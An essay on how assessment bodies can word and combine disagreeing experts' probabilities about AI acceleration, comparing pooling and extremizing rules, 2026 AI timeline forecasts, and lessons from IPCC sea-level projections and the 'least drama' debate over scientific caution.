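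Positive phrasing hardly changes the probability people infer, but it keeps them thinking about how the event could happen. Numbers do the same. When Juanchich and colleagues described an event as having a "10–33% probability", 79% of readers focused on how it could happen. Readers given this range also thought that about 62 in 100 scientists would agree with the projection, compared with 42 in 100 for "unlikely". The effect on perceived agreement was smaller or absent when a projection went beyond what people already expected, so the wording might not raise perceived agreement much for claims about AI that readers find far-fetched.

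None of the eight experiments tested "unlikely" with its percentage range beside it, so we don't know whether the numbers would cancel the word's negative pull. An assessment body could avoid the question by writing "a small probability (8–20%)", and it could easily test both versions on readers before publishing.

Juanchich and colleagues would keep "unlikely", which works well for claims that readers can safely set aside, such as the idea that current climate change is natural. A threefold acceleration of AI with a probability of 8–20% is different, because an official may need to prepare for it even though it will probably not happen.

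## Combining experts who disagree into one statement

An assessment body needs a probability before it can word one well, and its members will often disagree about the number. Suppose five experts each estimate the probability that, by a set date, AI progress on a stated measure will be at least three times as fast as in a stated earlier period. Their estimates are 2%, 8%, 20%, 50% and 80%.

If the body publishes only what all five experts accept, it can write that the probability is between 2% and 80%. That range runs from "very unlikely" to "likely" on the IPCC's scale, so no single likelihood term covers it, and the drafters will probably settle on "possible". Kent reserved that word for cases where the estimator cannot assign odds, but all five experts did assign them. The statement is weak because everyone had to sign it, not because any of them was timid.

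Adding experts makes this worse, because a range that must include every expert's view can widen when someone joins but never narrow. If the experts' views are independent draws from one pool of opinion, the chance that the next expert falls outside the range of the first *n* is 2/(*n* + 1), or one in three after five experts. A body that recruits widely will therefore tend to produce weaker unanimous statements.

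### Median, mean and geometric mean of odds

The alternative is pooling, which combines several experts' probabilities into one. The simplest rule takes the median, or middle value, which is 20% here. The mean is 32%:

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*

A third rule converts each probability into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability:

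*ō* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and then *p* = *ō*/(1 + *ō*)

The five experts' odds are about 0.020, 0.087, 0.25, 1 and 4. Their geometric mean is 0.28, which corresponds to a probability of about 22%.

The rule used to combine the experts' estimates can determine the decision. If a precaution costs a quarter of the damage it would prevent, it is worth buying when the probability of that damage is above 25%. An official given the mean would therefore buy it, while one given the median or the geometric mean of odds would not.

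The mean is the right rule when one expert has the correct picture and each is equally likely to be that expert, because the overall probability is then exactly the mean of theirs. Means also keep the probabilities of a set of scenarios adding up to 100%, which medians may not. Suppose three forecasters divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 60/30/10, 20/60/20 and 10/30/60. The medians are 20%, 30% and 20%, which leaves 30% unaccounted for, while the means are 30%, 40% and 30%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) switches from medians to means when reporting scenarios so that the totals come to 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

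The median is easier to defend when some answers may be mistakes, as in METR's pilot study, where participants seem to have understood some concepts differently. One absurd answer hardly changes it. But the median can also stay the same when it should change. If the two highest of the five experts raised their estimates from 50% and 80% to 90% and 99%, the median would still be 20%.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who study the same evidence and whose errors multiply the odds up or down. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, consider this rather implausible because it assumes that forecasters all apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes. The rule also lets one very confident expert change the result a lot. If the lowest of the five answers went from 2% to 0.02%, the result would fall from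 22% to 10%, while the mean would drop by less than half a percentage point. A single answer of 0% forces the result to 0%.

The results of all three rules depend on which experts are included. Adding two experts who both say 65% would raise the mean from 32% to 41% and the median from 20% to 50%. When a field is split into camps, the pooled figure partly reflects how many experts from each camp were invited.

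### Why averages sit too close to 50%

Averages also tend to be too moderate. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) gives two causes, one of which is that the probability scale stops at 0% and 100%, so random errors push the mean toward the middle. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and two experts misjudge the odds by a factor of four in opposite directions. They answer 99% and 83%, and the mean is 91%. The median avoids this distortion in larger groups, and the geometric mean of odds arguably does too.

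The other cause affects all three rules. Each expert knows only part of the evidence and sensibly gives a less extreme probability to allow for the rest. Averaging preserves that caution, even though the experts together know more than any one of them.

Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Heads is twice as probable with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster's odds that the coin is two-headed rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the right combined probability is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, the odds double again, to 4:1, and the right combined probability is 4/5. Every averaging rule gives 2/3 in both cases, because an average always lies within the range of the forecasts.

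Extremizing is the usual correction, and it pushes the pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%. A common method raises the pooled odds to a power *d* greater than 1:

*o*\* = *ō*^*d*

With *d* = 2, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, which is correct for two separate flips. For a shared flip, *d* should be 1, which leaves the odds at 2 to 1.

Even when its members agree, a committee can greatly understate a probability by ignoring that their evidence is independent. Suppose five experts all started at 50% and each reached 60% from a different, independent piece of evidence. Their combined odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. If the committee only records their agreement, it will publish 60% and write "more likely than not", although the combined evidence supports "likely".

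The right amount of extremizing depends on how much evidence the experts share. Satopää and colleagues expect it to increase with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and to decrease with collaboration and the difficulty of the problem. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise recommends little extremizing for members of a close team and a great deal for people with widely different sources.

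The members of an assessment body can also share their evidence and then give their probabilities again, which is better than applying a formula. After a good exchange, each probability already reflects most of what the group knows, so a formula has little left to correct.

### When extremizing misleads

Experts on AI acceleration probably share a lot of evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's November report on Anthropic as the biggest single source for their new forecast, and many of their critics are arguing about the same report. Ten forecasters who have all read it provide something closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows that shared information weakens the case for extremizing and can even reverse it, so that the best pooled forecast is less extreme than the average.

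They also dispute what "extreme" should mean. Rain falls in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast, although it is nearer to 50%. On their view the push should go away from the base rate. If *o*₀ stands for the odds that everyone would have started from, the correction becomes

*o*\* = *o*₀ × (*ō*/*o*₀)^*d*

With a *d* of 1.5 and a starting point of 50%, extremizing lowers the five experts' 22% to 13%. If the starting point is instead a base rate of 10%, extremizing raises the figure to 31%, because 22% is then a sign that the evidence favors acceleration. Since AI acceleration has no agreed base rate, experts could reasonably disagree about the direction of the correction as well as its size.

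Choosing the value of *d* is another difficulty. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that *d* is a free parameter, which an analyst can tune to past data. For this tuning, an analyst has many settled questions from geopolitical tournaments but very few about AI acceleration.

Extremizing can also magnify an error the experts share. Satopää and colleagues assume that each forecaster is well calibrated, and there is some reason to doubt that for AI forecasts. In a survey from late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a difficult coding benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. If experts as a group underestimate progress, pushing their low probabilities lower makes the forecast worse. An assessment body without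 a track record for estimating how much to extremize would do better to publish the unadjusted figure and explain how much evidence its members share.

### The spread of AI forecasts in 2026

Two prominent forecasts from 2026 look very far apart. One is from the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, and the other is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

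| | AI Futures Project, November | Forecasting Research Institute, June |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Six authors of one post | A large panel of experts and superforecasters |
| When they answered | After METR's report on Anthropic | April 20 to May 11, before it |
| Event | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Most panelists agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists |
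| Form of the question | Probability before 2028 | Year, supposing that it happens before 2100 |
| Answer | 35–65% | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A system that a company kept for its own researchers would not count, however capable, but it could still meet the AI Futures Project's description.

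Headlines that cite 2050 make this panel sound more confident of AGI by then than it is, because that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median forecast gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A single forecaster with these views would put the overall probability of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would not reach even odds until some time between 2050 and 2065.

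These differences explain part of the gap but surely not all of it. The AI Futures Project sets a higher bar for ability, since it requires AI to beat the top experts and not just a strong professional. Yet it expects AI to do so much sooner. The November evidence may have changed some of the June panelists' forecasts, though probably not by two decades. Averaging the two forecasts by any rule would be a mistake, because the result would not be the probability of any particular event.

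The same authors also expect a "superhuman AI researcher", their name for AI that can replace the best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They moved their forecast earlier only recently. As late as August, the author who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and agrees that such a researcher would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, focuses on that second step. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic's acceleration is evidence about automating AI research, that people with long timelines mostly think the next obstacle is collecting data in other fields, and that METR's report has no evidence about that obstacle.

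Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive, which would explain some of it. In informal polls there, staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times as fast. But at OpenAI, the median researcher would give up only about 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the newest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes the work about 1.3 times as fast. The OpenAI question seems better because enthusiasm is less likely to inflate answers about a trade-off, though it concerns a different company.

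A single probability hides where these people part ways. If AI needs to automate research before it can beat the top experts at everything, then

P(beats top experts before 2028) = P(automates research in time) × P(beats top experts before 2028 | automates research in time)

Two forecasters could both give the first term 60% and still reach overall estimates of 48% and 12%, because one gives the second term 80% and the other gives it 20%. More data on research at Anthropic would do little to reduce their disagreement.

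Opinions vary widely inside the panel too. For quantities such as the share of work hours that AI will assist, Murphy and colleagues collected each forecaster's range as well as a best guess. This let them attribute 49% of the total variation to uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% to disagreement between forecasters. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Because Murphy and colleagues published this spread as well as the median, readers can see that sizable groups gave much higher or lower probabilities, and the institute can compare how each group does on other questions.

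### Five ways to write the sentence

The five experts' views could reach an official in quite different forms.

| Form | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| One pooled number | "The probability is about 20% (median of five experts)." |
| A range | "The probability is between 2% and 80%." |
| The full distribution of views | "The five experts gave 2%, 8%, 20%, 50% and 80%." |
| A named minority view | "Three members put the probability at 20% or less. Lee and Okafor put it at 50% or more, because they expect AI to need few large experiments." |
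| Separate statements for each school | "If progress depends on large experiments, the probability is 2–20%. If it does not, the probability is 50–80%." |

A pooled number is the easiest to use because an official can compare it with the cost of a precaution, and somebody can later score it against the outcome. But a pooled 20% looks the same whether all five experts said 20% or only one did. The body should choose the pooling rule before it sees the answers, or members will be tempted to argue for whichever rule favors their side.

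The range is ambiguous, although it looks more honest. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* explains that a probability "between .1 and .9" can mean that every expert is equally vague or that some say .1 and others .9, and readers cannot tell which. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% is ambiguous in the same way when people quote it alone. More research is the obvious remedy if the experts are vague, but if they are sure of opposite things, it would be more useful to find out which assumption divides them. Dropping the top and bottom experts, which gives 8–50% here, makes the range more stable but does not remove the ambiguity.

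Publishing the full distribution solves that problem and takes little space. Five experts' estimates fit on one line, and a small chart would do for the 40 members of the UN Panel. Readers can work out the mean, the median or the share of members above a threshold they choose. Some will pick the number they like, but they can already do that by picking an expert, and the distribution at least shows how many others gave similar estimates.

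Careful labels matter because a share of experts is easy to confuse with a probability. Murphy and colleagues asked panelists what the panel would say in 2030 about the pace of AI, and first reported a 23% chance of the "rapid" scenario. The institute later reworded the result to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Someone who was sure that exactly 23% would choose "rapid" would see almost no chance of a majority choosing it.

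A named minority view gives reasons, which numbers alone do not, and lets members sign a report without pretending to agree. It would also answer the complaint that the UN Panel's general disclaimer obscures who disagrees with what. Dissenters may face pressure from governments or employers, so a body might let them give their reasons anonymously. It should also avoid presenting them as if they all held the same view. For example, Mowshowitz and Tadepalli both reject the AI Futures Project's forecast, but Mowshowitz accepts the step that Tadepalli doubts most.

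Separate statements work best when the experts differ over one premise that evidence could settle. An official then knows what evidence to watch for, and the body can update the report by announcing whether the premise has held up. If the schools differ on many points, the statements become competing essays. They also leave the official to decide how much weight each school deserves, which is the judgment that governments wanted from the experts.

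When experts disagree as much as they do about AI acceleration, the best default is probably to report the full distribution of their estimates along with the median. If they can identify the premise they disagree on, they should add a conditional statement for each side. This takes three or four sentences instead of one, but the question is important enough to justify the length.

### What climate scientists tried with sea level

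The IPCC faced the same problem with ice sheets. Its 2007 report projected 18 to 59 cm of sea-level rise by the 2090s, but that range left out future rapid changes in ice flow because scientists understood them too poorly to agree on a number. The report noted the omission and added that larger values could not be ruled out, but readers can remember "59 cm" much more easily than a note about what it omits.

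Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticized this approach the same year in *The Limits of Consensus*, an article in *Science*. They argued that the search for consensus had focused policymakers on the expected outcome, when they also needed to understand the extreme possibilities that consensus can leave out. Their remedies included reporting the members' disagreements in the summaries as well as the chapters, and making greater use of expert elicitation.

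Structured elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting experts' probabilities. In one well-known version, the experts first answer test questions about their field whose answers the organizers already know. Each question asks about a quantity, and the experts give a low value they think it has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The organizers give better scores to experts whose ranges are narrow but still contain the true value about 90% of the time. They then ask the real questions and give more weight to the experts with better scores.

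Twenty-two ice-sheet specialists went through this procedure in 2018, and Jonathan Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues published the results the next year. For 5°C of warming, the pooled median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. The 178 cm figure came from private answers and a weighting rule that the organizers had fixed beforehand, and no plenary had to approve it.

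A body assessing AI could copy most of this. Its test questions could cover benchmark results or training runs that companies have measured but not yet released. It is uncertain whether skill at such questions carries over to forecasting AI acceleration, and weighting experts by their scores may not be worth the trouble. Lichtendahl and colleagues quote an earlier finding that simple averages "seem to work as well as or better than fancier combining methods". The private answers and recorded reasons are probably more valuable than the weighting.

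In its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC kept a consensus range and put a storyline next to it. With very high emissions, the likely rise in sea level by 2100 was about 0.6 to 1 meter. The IPCC said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters, which could happen if floating ice shelves broke up early, the Antarctic ice behind them retreated abruptly, and Greenland melted faster than projected. It had low confidence in this outcome and drew partly on the 2018 elicitation to describe it. The IPCC calls such cases "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes.

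A storyline of this kind suits a body whose members cannot agree on a probability, because they only have to agree that the chain of events is coherent. For AI acceleration, it might begin with one company automating most of its research and then describe the signs outsiders would see at each stage. The IPCC's label "low-likelihood" would be a poor fit, because its glossary applies the term to outcomes whose probability is low *or not well known*, and most readers will assume it means only the former. If one expert said 2% and another said 80%, the body would be siding with the first by putting that label in the title of the box.

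## Checking for excess caution: the "least drama" claim and the climate record

No pooling rule can remove a bias that all the experts share. If every member of a panel reports a third less than they privately expect, the median will be a third too low, and no one could detect the error from the spread of answers. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists share such a bias, which they call "erring on the side of least drama".

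Two historians of science, Keynyn Brysse and Naomi Oreskes, made the "least drama" claim with the social scientist Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer, the climate scientist who criticized the IPCC's search for consensus in 2007. They argue that scientists tend to err toward less alarming conclusions because scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic result than for an unsurprising one. They were responding to climate skeptics, who often accuse scientists of exaggerating to gain attention and funding.

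The "least drama" claim is that projections of climate change turn out too low more often than too high, and that a professional culture of restraint is the cause. The pattern and the culture could each exist without the other, since projections can be too low for purely technical reasons and restrained scientists can make accurate ones.

### Projections that came out too low

Brysse and colleagues collected earlier reviews that had compared projections with later observations, rather than running a new comparison. Most of the projections came from the IPCC's physical scientists in Working Group I.

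| Projection | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level, 2001 report: under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| Arctic summer sea ice, models behind the 2007 report | Much faster loss, with record lows in 2007 and 2012 | Too low |
| Heavier rain in regions that were already rainy | A faster increase than predicted | Too low |
| Carbon dioxide emissions, scenarios from 1999 | Close to the highest scenarios | Too low |
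| Temperature, 2001 report | In the upper part of the projected range | None clear |
| Temperature, 1990 report | Less warming than projected | Too high |
| Sea level, 1990 report | Less than the median projection | Too high |

They add that no IPCC projection had yet included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. They find that the IPCC's conclusions on hurricanes were somewhat stronger than those of a later group of ten experts. Overall, they see either no bias or underestimation in the three assessments after the first.

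The list is suggestive, but it is not a representative sample. Brysse and colleagues used comparisons that others had chosen to make, and scientists are more likely to write about a change that surprised them than about one that went as expected. The reviews also share much of their data. Carbon dioxide emissions hardly belong on the list, since they depend on economies and energy policy, and climate scientists' dislike of drama cannot explain them.

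The sea-level comparison covers only 13 years, which is short for a quantity that fluctuates from decade to decade. The IPCC (2007) estimated that natural variability might account for about 1 mm a year of the rise between 1993 and 2003. If so, much of the apparent error in the 2001 projection came from the choice of years.

### The Arctic ozone warning of 1992

In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole like the one over Antarctica could open over the Arctic that spring. They had found very high levels of chlorine monoxide, so severe ozone loss was possible once sunlight returned. But the process also needs cloud particles that form only in extreme cold. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared.

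The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a scientist at another US agency compared the episode to Chicken Little. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Nineteen years later, after an unusually long cold spell, the Arctic did have an ozone hole comparable to those seen over Antarctica in some years.

This is an over-prediction, so it does not support the pattern of under-prediction. Brysse and colleagues cite it as evidence for their proposed cause of that pattern, because scientists became more cautious after critics attacked them for a false alarm. They know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too calm.

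Their interviews provide more direct evidence. The least drama claim depends on a gap between what scientists believe and what they publish, and comparing projections with outcomes cannot reveal one. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those in the IPCC's report. Neil Harris, a contributing author to two IPCC reports, thought that each report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. These are two people's opinions, though, and both men were ozone specialists.

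### How the Fourth Assessment arrived at 59 cm

The West Antarctic Ice Sheet is the most important case. Its disintegration could raise sea level by 3 to 6 meters over centuries to millennia. In 2001 the IPCC considered it very unlikely that the ice sheet would make a major contribution to sea level rise this century. In the years before the 2007 report, observers found parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than the models simulated.

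The IPCC had no model of ice flow that it trusted, so it added up the parts of sea-level rise it could calculate and assumed that the recent extra ice flow would continue at a constant rate. In a 2007 post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Stefan Rahmstorf, who was in the German delegation that helped approve the summary, gives the central estimates for the scenario with the most warming.

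| Contribution to sea level by about 2095 | Central estimate |
|---|---|
| Expansion of warmer seawater | 28 cm |
| Glaciers and small ice caps | 12 cm |
| Snowfall and surface melting on Greenland and Antarctica | −3 cm |
| Faster ice flow, held at its 1993–2003 rate | 3 cm |
| Total | 40 cm |

In this estimate, the two great ice sheets add nothing to sea level. The 59 cm figure is the upper end of the range for the same scenario. The IPCC also tried two other assumptions about ice flow. If the recent speed-up fades, sea level rises 2 cm less. If it grows in step with global temperature, the upper end rises by 10 to 20 cm, depending on the scenario. The IPCC wrote that it could not assess how likely any of the three assumptions was. Its *Summary for Policymakers* mentioned the 10 to 20 cm in the text, but the table showed only the range with constant flow.

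Many journalists compared the new 59 cm with the 88 cm in the 2001 report and announced that the IPCC had lowered its forecast. Rahmstorf shows that the two figures measure different things. The 88 cm included 18 cm for uncertainty about land ice, and removing that leaves 70 cm. Stopping at 2095 instead of 2100 lowers it to 65 cm, and using a 90% range instead of 95% lowers it to about 62 cm. On a comparable basis, the upper end had fallen by about 3 cm instead of 29.

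The German delegation proposed taking the ice-flow term out of the table and discussing it only in the text, so that readers could see exactly what the table covered. Nobody supported the proposal, and one reason the authors gave was that they could not recalculate the numbers quickly. The clearer table would have shown slightly lower numbers, so the more honest choice here was the less dramatic one. The delegation also tried and failed to add a sentence to the summary saying that the models had underestimated past sea-level rise, giving 1.2 mm a year for 1961–2003 when the observed rate was 1.8 mm. Leaving that sentence out looks more like excess caution, because the evidence was in the full report and pointed toward a larger risk.

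According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors could have used the existing ice-sheet models with strong caveats, shown the results of several rough methods, or described their range as a probable lower bound. Some of the authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgment they could with the available evidence. Brysse and colleagues find it equally plausible that the authors were too cautious, and suggest that refusing to give an estimate might be "the ultimate version of under-prediction".

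That last step is debatable. An author who declines to give a number has not predicted a low one, and the IPCC's rules often require authors to decline when they understand a process poorly. But a reader who sees a total that omits part of the sum will probably treat that part as zero. The damage came mainly from printing a precise partial total, which readers took as complete.

### Four possible mechanisms

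At least four different mechanisms could make an assessment too cautious, and they need different remedies.

The first is individual reticence, in which a scientist privately expects something worse than they will say in public. *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007) describes an example from a lawsuit that car manufacturers brought against California's air regulator. James Hansen, then at NASA, had testified that the sea would probably rise by more than a meter this century if emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen could not do so on the spot, although glaciologists had expressed deep concern to him in private.

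Hansen suspected a "John Mercer effect", after the glaciologist who warned in 1978 that warming could destroy the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. He had noticed that scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative, and he believed that cautious scientists did better at getting research money. If he was right, scientists had a financial incentive to be cautious, which is the reverse of what skeptics allege. But Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove that reticence existed. People who cite him as a critic of the IPCC's caution often miss that he called reticence "fine for the IPCC", whose authority depends on care, and wanted individual scientists to say more.

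One way to look for reticence is to question experts anonymously. Participants at a 1989 conference told a journalist that in a secret ballot most of them would say greenhouse warming had probably begun, though they were reluctant to say so to Congress. In a later survey, most experts predicted more sea-level rise by 2100 than the IPCC's 2013 "likely" range. Reticence would produce this result, but the experts surveyed may simply have disagreed with the IPCC's authors.

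A second mechanism is leaving out what nobody can quantify. A team that accepts only model results will omit rapid ice flow even if no member fears alarming people or dislikes drama. The direction of the error depends on what is missing, and in 2007 the omissions mostly lowered the projected sea-level rise. Besides the possible acceleration of ice flow, the projected range excluded the extra warming that would occur if land and oceans absorbed less carbon dioxide. Rahmstorf estimated that this warming could add about 15 cm to the upper end.

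Accusations of alarmism are a third possible cause of caution. After the IPCC's 1995 report attributed global warming to human activity, the fossil fuel industry attacked Ben Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter, and Harris thought this had made later authors more careful. Brysse and colleagues accept that such attacks matter but doubt they are the main cause, because the IPCC is international and the pattern began before many of the attacks. They think outside pressure works mainly because it pushes scientists in a direction they already favor.

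"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" supports its claim that scientists favor less dramatic conclusions with an example from a debate with no obvious politics. When researchers proposed in the 1980s that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, many geologists resisted, and one paleontologist described a preference for the least astonishing explanation. This is good evidence that scientists resist surprising claims, but such resistance is not always a bias, because a less probable claim needs more evidence. Suppose a finding multiplies the odds of a claim by four. A claim that started at 50% rises to 80%, while one that started at 5% rises only to about 17%.

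Caution becomes a bias when scientists demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for an equally surprising reassuring one. The dinosaur debate does not test this, because there was no equally surprising but reassuring theory to compare. Brysse and colleagues rely on their list of under-predictions to show the asymmetry, so their argument that this bias is the cause is no stronger than their evidence that scientists tend to under-predict.

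The fourth mechanism is group drafting. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed people involved in the West Antarctic case. They concluded that IPCC authors became less certain partly because of new information and partly because of how the IPCC chose the writing groups' members and how those groups worked together. Other teams in the same assessment handled disagreement differently. The climate sensitivity team showed the full spread of plausible values, and Working Group II gave a range for long-term ice loss.

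In the long extracts in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012), the people interviewed never mention pressure to reach a consensus. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who has often criticized the IPCC, blames overconfidence in the 2001 report and a failure in 2007 to explain clearly what had changed. She sees no misconduct. Her reading fits the facts well. If the IPCC had been less sure in 2001 that the ice sheet was stable, the new observations would have caused less confusion.

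*Discerning Experts*, a 2019 book, examines how experts worked on assessments of acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. It describes experts feeling they need to speak with one voice so that disagreement won't look like ignorance. People can feel this need without anyone pressing them, which may be why the interviewees reported no pressure. But the book is not an independent check on the least drama claim, because the four researchers who proposed the claim wrote the book with three others.

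Seeking agreement can also lower an estimate when nobody is averse to drama. Suppose five experts expect sea-level rises of 30, 40, 50, 70 and 200 cm. Their mean is 78 cm. If the group drops the highest and lowest values because few members support them, the mean falls to about 53 cm. It falls even though the group treated both ends alike, because the highest value was much further from the rest than the lowest. Expert opinion about ice sheets is often skewed this way.

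| Mechanism | Evidence that would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reticence | Anonymous answers more alarming than public ones | Collect estimates privately |
| Leaving out what nobody can quantify | A missing part that would probably push the total one way | Print its direction and rough size beside the total |
| Accusations of alarmism | More cautious statements after attacks, with the evidence unchanged | Fix the rules for wording in advance |
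| Group drafting | A published range that excludes some members' estimates | Publish the spread of estimates |

### Counting cautious words

Wording seems easier to measure than motives. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 calibrated terms in Working Group I's part of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, 1,979 for confidence and 1,212 for likelihood. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were in the low to medium range, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms, such as "virtually certain", were rare throughout.

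Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative" and contrast it with the overwhelming agreement that humans are changing the climate. They suspect political attacks may be the main reason for it. But they also describe several innocent reasons, which together considerably weaken the case for that explanation.

One reason is that the count misses the most certain findings, which authors can state as plain fact, so a sentence like "Warming of the climate system is unequivocal" is not counted. The rules also encourage authors to discuss improbable but severe outcomes, which produces weaker terms. And the IPCC's "likely" can cover findings that are nearly certain.

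The subject also affects how many findings are rated uncertain, because a single well-established effect can have many causes that scientists understand less well. The IPCC stated as fact that the climate system had taken up energy, but it rated ten contributing factors separately and had only low or medium confidence in six of them. A simple count would therefore show mostly uncertain findings, even though the main one is very certain.

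The count also ignores the direction of the statements. It treats "likely" and "unlikely" as equally strong, which is reasonable for measuring certainty but not alarm. It is worrying that climate sensitivity is "extremely unlikely to be less than 1°C", but reassuring that it is "very unlikely to be greater than 6°C". Low confidence in a reassuring finding may even increase a reader's concern.

Cautious wording is correct when the evidence is weak, so the wording alone can't show whether an assessment was too cautious. Someone who thinks "medium confidence" was too cautious would have to show that the findings deserved a higher rating. For likelihood terms, that means checking whether outcomes rated "likely" happened more often than the authors' actual probabilities implied.

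### The case against a general tendency

In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), NASA climate modeler Gavin Schmidt finds the evidence for the "least drama" claim unconvincing. He accepts that the IPCC has made mistakes, including about ice sheets. He thinks the examples show that scientists prefer quantitative to qualitative reasoning, and that they should explain more clearly what their predictions depend on. The 1992 ozone warning, for example, depended on the weather staying cold.

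Schmidt also points out that plenty of scientists make dramatic predictions. In the 2010s, two researchers forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve. Schmidt was among the critics, and he says they objected because the forecast lacked a physical basis, not because it was dramatic. In 2008, another group predicted imminent global cooling, also without strong support.

He also objects that the claim is hard to disprove. A scientist who is holding back will not admit it, so someone who believes the claim can dismiss anyone who doubts a catastrophe as reticent. This is a serious problem when people apply the claim to individuals, but less serious for assessments, whose projections have dates and numbers that outsiders can check.

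In a comment under the post, "stefan" defends part of the claim, arguing that dramatic predictions are the exception, that scientists who make them risk ridicule and lost credibility, and that consensus writing plausibly pulls a text toward what most authors can accept. According to a report on BioEd Online, Hansen's outspokenness dismayed colleagues who were uncomfortable with his impatience, which suggests that these social risks are real. But neither the example of a few outspoken scientists nor their colleagues' disapproval shows what happens when a large group drafts a summary.

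Schmidt agrees with Brysse and colleagues that the IPCC could have presented its 2007 sea-level range better. A preference for what can be quantified is enough to explain the range, but they disagree about whether an aversion to drama also influenced the choice. An official who only needs to correct the number can set this dispute aside and ask whether the missing part would raise or lower it. The IPCC still needs to consider the dispute, because authors who dislike drama might also write their caveats too cautiously.

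The IPCC has also made a notorious error toward alarm. Its 2007 volume on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, about three centuries earlier than intended. If scientists always demanded extra evidence for dramatic claims, someone should have caught this one in review. A fair count of the IPCC's mistakes has to include this error, but one error cannot refute a tendency that allows exceptions. The least drama claim is also mainly about Group I, which did not write that volume.

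### Temperature and sea level since the projections

In the best-known test of old temperature projections, published in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections from between 1970 and 2007 with what happened afterward. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, and 14 were after the researchers accounted for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. There is therefore little sign that projections of global temperature were generally too low.

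Sea-level projections should provide the strongest support for the "least drama" claim. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) presents a database of 74 studies, which lets readers compare the IPCC's ranges with those of individual researchers.

| IPCC report | Projected rise this century | Treatment of the ice sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 31–110 cm | Stable, with small changes from snowfall and melting |
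| 1996 | 13–94 cm | No separate allowance for rapid flow |
| 2001 | 9–88 cm | West Antarctic flow changes left out as very unlikely |
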